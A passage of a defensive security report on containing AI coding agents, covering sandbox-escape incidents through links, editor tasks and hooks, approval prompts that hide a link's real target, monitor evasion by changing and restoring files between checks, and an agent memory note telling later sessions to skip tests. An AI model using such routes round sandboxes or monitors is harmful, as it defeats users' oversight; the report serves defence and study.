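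| A replaced copy of Python | Cursor | Succeeded | Blocked |
| An editor task | Antigravity | Succeeded | Held |
| An agent hook | Cursor | Succeeded | Held |
| A privileged service such as Docker | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Blocked | Blocked |
| A project file that was a link to a file elsewhere | Six assistants | Succeeded | Blocked |

In the last incident, the assistants asked for approval but showed the user only the link's name. The user could approve what looked like a change to a project file when the assistant was about to change a file in the home folder. Commey's broker shows the link's real target.

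The typical sandbox stopped the four attacks that ran inside a command and needed to reach something outside the workspace. Of the six it missed, five only had to change a file in the workspace. The sixth wrote through a link using the file-editing tool, which ran outside the sandbox.

Commey reproduced how each incident worked but did not run the affected products. In the original incidents, the seven agents ran Git outside their sandboxes, and three products let commands reach Docker. Commey's typical sandbox contained both attacks because it ran Git inside and blocked the connection to Docker. It is stricter than some real products in these two respects, but it lacks the protected paths that Claude Code has.

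### What the new design costs

The new design completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations and asked for approval eight times. The three failures involved starting another program, creating a Python environment and reading configuration through Python. It completed four of seven longer workflows. The typical sandbox completed all 46 operations and all seven workflows.

A request that does no work takes 4 milliseconds, and starting a program takes 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with the new design than without it. Few users would notice these delays next to the time a model takes to respond.

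The ban on starting further programs is a much larger limitation, because build tools routinely start compilers and other helpers. It made the longer workflows fail when they created a Python environment and when they used one common way of committing changes in Git. Commey explains that lifting the ban would require guaranteeing that everything a program starts ends with the request, which Linux can do but the macOS prototype can't. He has not built a Linux version, which would need another way to protect files inside the workspace because of Landlock's limits.

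The security and usability results also rely on opposite assumptions about the reviewer. During the attacks, nobody acted on the 14 requests held for review, so none went ahead, while a simulated reviewer approved every request during the ordinary work. The experiment didn't test how well real reviewers can tell harmful requests from useful ones. Eight requests in 46 operations may also be enough to make some users approve them without reading.

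The attacks were fixed scripts that no model chose or adapted. This is a reasonable way to test a barrier, because the result doesn't depend on whether a model follows an injected instruction. But Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence, and while doing so found eight flaws in his design, seven of them mismatches between a name and an object. He fixed these before the final test, but notes that adding attacks kept revealing more flaws. The result of two successes in 74 therefore doesn't predict how well the design would withstand new kinds of attack.

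### Strict sandboxes and the people who use them

Some users in the 290 reports had switched off the sandbox, so it couldn't protect them. Zhong and colleagues count 41 reports in which the sandbox didn't suit the work. Some were too strict, while others let the agent delete project files. The reports don't show how common such problems are.

Anthropic's list of known problems with Claude Code's sandbox suggests that developers may run into them often. Docker doesn't work in the sandbox, and most database clients can't connect from inside it. On macOS, Git can't fetch or send code over SSH. Protected paths can also interfere with normal work. If a teammate has changed a protected settings file, Git can't replace the local copy when the agent merges that change. The user then has to run the command outside the sandbox, even though the sandbox correctly blocked a change to a sensitive file.

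Permission rules have a similar problem. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* reports 64 refusals in seven weeks of ordinary work. In 54 of these, the agent had combined several commands and the harness refused them all because of one. The list of forbidden commands and paths grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks, although it protected the same two locations throughout. Rules that limit what a process can do to a file avoid much of this work because they don't need to anticipate every command.

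A sandbox can also reduce interruptions, which gives users a reason to leave it on. Claude Code has a mode in which most sandboxed commands run without user approval, since the operating system already limits what they can do. OpenAI's Codex similarly lets everyday actions run freely within set limits and stops riskier ones for review.

But fewer approval requests mean that nobody checks the workspace files as the agent writes them. Codex can have a model review requests to leave the sandbox, and that model looks for signs of lasting damage to security, among other things. Actions inside the sandbox skip this review, so a harmful build file in the workspace would get past both the sandbox and the reviewer.

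Agents still need limits on what they can access, even as models improve. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic argues that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do grows as agents gain more access.

For everyday work, the most useful sandbox settings are probably those that block few legitimate commands. Making editor settings, hooks and Git configuration read-only blocks few, because most coding tasks don't need to change them. When a command fails, Anthropic recommends allowing the one folder or network address it needs instead of running the whole command outside the sandbox. This keeps the other limits in force.

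Unattended work needs stronger separation, since nobody is there to notice a bad request. Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime when approval requests are off. An organisation can also require the built-in sandbox and forbid retries outside it. When it does, Claude Code 2.1.285 and later ignores repository settings that would loosen the sandbox.

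## Reviewing, undoing and cleaning up what an agent wrote

Every useful agent session leaves files behind, even in a strict sandbox. Someone has to decide which ones to keep, preferably before another program reads them. Blocking the agent from writing to the riskiest places reduces the number of these decisions.

### What NVIDIA's guidance interrupts

In January 2026, NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, published guidance for running coding agents. The team considers the first three measures in the table mandatory and recommends the others.

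| Measure | What it interrupts | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Block writes outside the workspace | The write, for start-up files, global settings and shared program folders | Installing tools needs approval or manual work |
| Block agent writes to configuration files anywhere | The write, for hooks, tool servers and instruction files | The user makes these changes by hand |
| Restrict the network | Nothing in the chain itself, but it limits what code in the sandbox can send or download | Approving new addresses or maintaining a list |
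| Never reuse an approval | A later write that an old approval would have let through | More requests |
| Discard the environment regularly | The trigger, if it has not yet occurred | Repeated set-up and downloads |
| Sandbox the editor and everything it starts | The reader's privileges | Extensions and hooks that need the host stop working |

A planted file can still run when the sandbox's network access is restricted. Once a program on the host reads the file, the sandbox's network rules don't apply to anything that program starts.

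NVIDIA acknowledges that people who face many approval requests start to approve them without reading. Its guidance therefore sorts actions into tiers so that few need the user's approval. The organisation blocks the most sensitive paths, and no approval can override the block. The agent can read and write freely in the workspace, apart from configuration files. A short list of exceptions allows for known needs, such as reading one particular login key. Anything else needs a new approval each time.

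Discarding the environment removes only the files inside it. NVIDIA suggests either a new environment for each task or a scheduled rebuild, such as a weekly one for a virtual machine. With a weekly rebuild, a planted file has up to a week to run. Neither option removes a hook from a project folder that the environment shares with the host.

The guidance draws on the team's experience, not on a controlled comparison of the measures. A later NVIDIA post, which covers six months of testing agents, gives some support for network limits. With these limits, the testers had to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable, although they could still often extract credentials through the chat. The post also recommends confining writes to a workspace from which nothing executes. A coding agent can't fully comply, because the user wants to run the code it writes.

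### Holding changes back until the user accepts them

Developers often review an agent's work in Git, which lists the changed files in a project. Zhong and colleagues note that this list leaves out files elsewhere on the machine and files Git is set to ignore. The agent can also delete Git's history, because Git keeps it in an ordinary folder. In their study, 40% of the reports that show whether the user could recover from the harm describe a permanent loss, and only 31% describe an easy recovery.

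Their filesystem, YoloFS, sits between the agent's commands and the disk on a Linux machine. A session works like this:

1. The agent runs a command. If the command changes a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone. From then on, the agent sees the new version.
2. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
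3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes on record so that the user can still examine them.
4. If a command tries to use a path that requires the user's decision, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path, the operation and the program. The user can answer for this one access or set a rule for the future. If no answer arrives in time, YoloFS refuses.
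5. At the end, the user reviews the overall changes and commits them to the disk, discards them or leaves them for later. The agent can't commit its own changes.

The fourth step is necessary because reading a secret cannot be undone. By default, YoloFS asks before a command uses the user's home folder.

Until the user commits the changes, editors and shells on the host still read the old files, so a planted task or start-up line can't take effect there. In the case of the malicious library whose build script reads an SSH key and changes the shell configuration, YoloFS would ask the user about access to the key and list the changed start-up file before anything outside the session could read that file.

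YoloFS covers only files, so returning to a snapshot doesn't recall data sent over the network or undo a request to an outside service. The final review can also include too many files for a person to check properly. In one performance test, which included building the Linux kernel, the session committed more than 100,000 files. Committing them took only an extra 3.5 seconds.

### What the YoloFS tests measured

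Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as one that checks or formats code, had hidden destructive effects. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, without being told to look for it. In one of those eight, it saw that a formatting tool had deleted two documents, went back to the earlier snapshot and then read the tool's script.

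In the remaining three tasks, the agent accepted the damage as part of the job. One script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The other two overwrote configuration files. YoloFS held all three sets of changes for review, but no real users took part, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have rejected them.

The two configuration cases are a concern because many files that start commands are also settings files. The agent looked at the new settings and treated them as normal. All 11 tasks involved deleting or overwriting existing files, and none involved planting something for another program to run. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing document easy to notice. An extra entry in a long settings file would probably be harder to spot.

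A second test measured interruptions. It used 112 routine tasks, each with a single file operation such as copying or deleting.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Requests per task inside the project | Requests per task outside the project | Requests per task overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
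| Copilot | 96% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The overall column also includes tasks that used links to files or folders elsewhere. YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's requests without reducing its success rate, but Codex needed no more requests than YoloFS did. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where YoloFS can allow changes because the user can still reject them later.

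These counts depend on remembered answers. The test program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, which NVIDIA advises against. YoloFS makes this safer for writes, because the changed file still appears in the final review, but a remembered permission to read a file gets no second check.

### Records of who wrote a file and who read it

If a harmful file gets past review, a provenance record can help investigators find it by showing where the file came from and which programs used it. Suppose an agent writes an editor task one afternoon, and the next morning the editor reads it and then starts an unfamiliar program. Each event could be normal on its own, but a record that connects them shows that the editor started the program after reading a file the agent wrote.

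The agent's own actions are the easiest part to record. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that logs each tool call with its inputs, the time, the model, and the files it read and wrote, with a hash of each file. The log shows which step produced a file, but not what the user's editor later did with it. *ADR* (2026) points out that ordinary security software can detect an agent writing a file, but not the prompt or reasoning that led to the write.

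According to Cohen and colleagues, Pillar's product records what the agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read it and what then ran. They say every escape in their series produces such a sequence. The claim about the product comes from its vendor, and they give no detection rate or number of false alarms.

Some academic evidence suggests that the approach can work. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor inside the Linux kernel that marks the agent's process. The mark spreads to any program the agent starts, any file a marked program writes, and any program that reads a marked file. When a marked program ends, the program that started it also receives the mark.

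The researchers tested the Agent-Warden monitor by having an agent's script write a file and rename it, after which an unrelated program on the host read the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the complete chain in all 120 runs, while a conventional log of the agent's application did not show the chain past the handoff to the other program. The monitor slowed the work by no more than 3.5% on average. But every run used the same scripted scenario, and the researchers knew in advance which chain to expect.

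The marks are kept in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts, but a start-up file can wait much longer than that to run. The rules can also mark too many files. If an editor opens one source file that an agent wrote, everything the editor saves afterwards is marked too, so a large share of the files on a developer's machine could soon carry the mark. The mark also does not show whether a file is harmful.

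Other tools have trouble recording events. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose systems under heavy load. The four that build a graph of connected events lost 90% to 100% of events in most workloads, and a record that incomplete can't rule out a handoff. The fifth lost none, but it produces a raw list of events that someone still has to connect.

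Linking a program to the agent action that started it can also go wrong. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) makes this link only when it finds exactly one matching program. In tests, it correctly made no link when several programs matched, but when the record of the real program was missing, a wrong one could appear to be the only match. Its portable monitoring method also made three test workloads take 62% to 409% longer.

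*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from recording events to controlling what they can influence. One example is *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that blocks actions based on what happened earlier. It can stop an agent from committing code until the tests have passed, even if the commit happens inside a script. It added 1.9% to the running time of agent tasks and up to 8.4% to kernel builds. But it controls only the agent and the programs the agent starts, so an editor that the user opened separately could still act on a planted task.

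A file can be unsafe even if the record of its origin is perfect. Microsoft (2026) reports that the 32 packages the worm variant Miasma infected in June 2026 came from Red Hat's own automated release process, so they carried authentic provenance signatures.

### Checking files for unexpected changes

File-integrity monitoring is simpler. The monitor stores a hash of each watched file while the file is known to be good, then reports any file whose hash later differs. It works without identifying which program changed a file, so it can't distinguish an agent's edit from the user's.

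Monitoring for changes works best on files that rarely change, such as start-up files, hooks and editor tasks, because a person can investigate each report. Source files and caches change too often for that. If a start-up file adds a folder to the search path, the monitor has to watch that folder too.

There is little direct evidence on how well such monitoring detects agent handoffs. The closest comes from Houssel and colleagues, who considered tools that compare the filesystem at intervals. An attacker can evade these tools by changing a file, using it and restoring it between two checks. A monitor that reports each write as it happens avoids this gap, provided the agent can't switch it off or edit the stored hashes.

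### Six files from one session

Suppose a user asks an agent to build a small program that forecasts sales. The agent works in a sandbox that can write to the project and the shared package cache. It also asks to edit the shell's start-up file, and the user agrees. Nothing suggests an attack. The session leaves six files:

| File | Reader | Trigger | Privilege | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code of the forecast program | Python | The user runs the program | The user's own | Inspect, then keep |
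| Pickle of the fitted model | The user's notebook | Loading the model | The user's own | Rebuild |
| Package cache | The package manager | The next install in any project | The user's own | Delete |
| Editor task that updates the forecast | The editor | Opening the folder | The user's own | Delete |
| Line in the shell's start-up file | The shell | Opening a terminal | The user's own | Inspect, then replace |
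| Memory note | The harness, which passes it to the model | The next session | Whatever the agent may do | Inspect, then keep in part |

The order matters because looking at a file in the wrong program can trigger it. The user should first read the editor task and the start-up line in a plain text viewer that doesn't load project settings. Opening the project in the editor would run the task, and opening a new terminal would run the start-up line.

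The task turns out to be harmless, but the user never asked for the forecast to update whenever the folder opens. The user can delete the task and still run the program by hand. The start-up line works, but it adds a workspace folder to the search path, and a later session could put a different program in that folder. The user removes the line, installs the finished tool in a folder that the agent can't change, and adds that folder to the search path instead.

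The memory note contains a statement that the sales figures exclude returned goods and an instruction to skip the tests because they fail on this machine. The user keeps the statement, which they know is true, and deletes the instruction, since the tests may have failed only because a library was missing.

The user can next read and test the source code as they would a colleague's. Most people would learn very little from reading the pickle, but the user can recreate the model without loading it by running the reviewed source code on the original sales data. They can then save the new model in a data-only format.

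Before this rebuild, the user should delete the cache and the libraries already installed in the project, because an altered library could affect the new model too. The user then checks the list of libraries and downloads them again. The download takes a few minutes, and replacing the libraries is much easier than inspecting thousands of files.

YoloFS would have helped with some of this by listing all the changed files in one place and asking before the agent wrote to the home folder, but the user would still have had to judge the start-up line and the note.

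### Recovering from a suspected compromise

Suppose the user learns a week later that one of the libraries was malicious. By then the user has run the forecast program on the host, so the library's code has run with the user's full privileges. It could have written files anywhere in the user's account, so the list of six may no longer be complete.

Removing the library affects only its own folder, so it would leave behind hooks and background services like those of Mini Shai-Hulud. Closing or deleting the agent's session doesn't remove them either.

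Blocking installation scripts does not stop every malicious package. Microsoft (2026) describes a July attack on AsyncAPI's npm packages in which the harmful code ran when a program imported an affected package. It then loaded a second program that could persist and receive new instructions. That program's password-stealing functions were switched off, but the attackers could have turned them on later. A developer who found no stolen passwords and removed only the package might have left the second program on the machine.

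Stolen credentials also remain useful after every harmful file has been deleted, because whoever copied them can use them from another computer. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert about the first Shai-Hulud worm, reports that the worm searched for GitHub tokens and keys to cloud services.

How much to rebuild depends on where the suspect code ran:

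| Where the code ran | What to rebuild | Which credentials to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Only in a sandbox with no network access or credentials | The sandbox, and the workspace from an earlier clean version | None, unless the workspace contained some |
| Only in a sandbox that could read credentials | The sandbox and the workspace | All those it could read |
| On the host, or nobody knows | The whole machine | All those that the user or the user's programs kept there |

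The first two rows apply only if no program on the host has since used a file from the workspace. The forecast example belongs in the last row.

Rebuilding a machine is disruptive, so a user may prefer to find and delete the harmful files. This is reasonable if the harmful code is well understood and had little access. It is much riskier if the code gained administrator rights, because it could have altered the tools the user relies on to check the machine. The June attack described by Microsoft gained such rights on some systems and tried to disable security monitoring.

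Responders disagree about when to replace credentials. After the TanStack attack in May, the security company Socket advised developers to replace all their secrets immediately, starting with npm and GitHub tokens, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. Replacing credentials quickly limits how long a thief can use the stolen ones. But revoking a token can set off the worm's deletion trap, so VentureBeat advises isolating the machine first.

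Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes a plan for doing this across many machines. The company centrally scanned all its devices in a way that avoided disturbing any active malware. If the scan had flagged a machine, Infinum would have disconnected it from the network and copied its disk. It would have replaced the credentials only after confirming that nothing could set off the deletion. Its account suggests that the scan flagged no machines, so these later steps went untested.

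If there may be a deletion trap, it is better to isolate the machine before revoking the credentials, as long as isolating it takes minutes rather than days. A thief who already has copies of the credentials can keep using them after the machine is disconnected, until they are revoked. Anyone who can't isolate the machine quickly could shut it down and revoke the credentials from another computer. The new credentials should never go onto the old system, where the malware could steal them too.

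Short-lived credentials make this work easier. NVIDIA recommends giving an agent a token that covers only the current task and revoking it when the task ends. An expired token doesn't need replacing, but the owner should still check how it was used while it was valid. The TanStack attackers needed only minutes to publish packages with a short-lived credential.

Before restoring projects, the owner has to look for changes made with the stolen credentials. Microsoft advises checking GitHub accounts for unexpected public repositories and checking build records for unusual network connections or scripts. The clean-up also has to cover every branch of each repository.

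The user can recover the forecast program's source code from a version saved before the malicious library arrived, and review any later changes by hand. They can get the sales data from its original source. The old pickle, package cache, editor settings, start-up file and agent memory should stay off the new machine.
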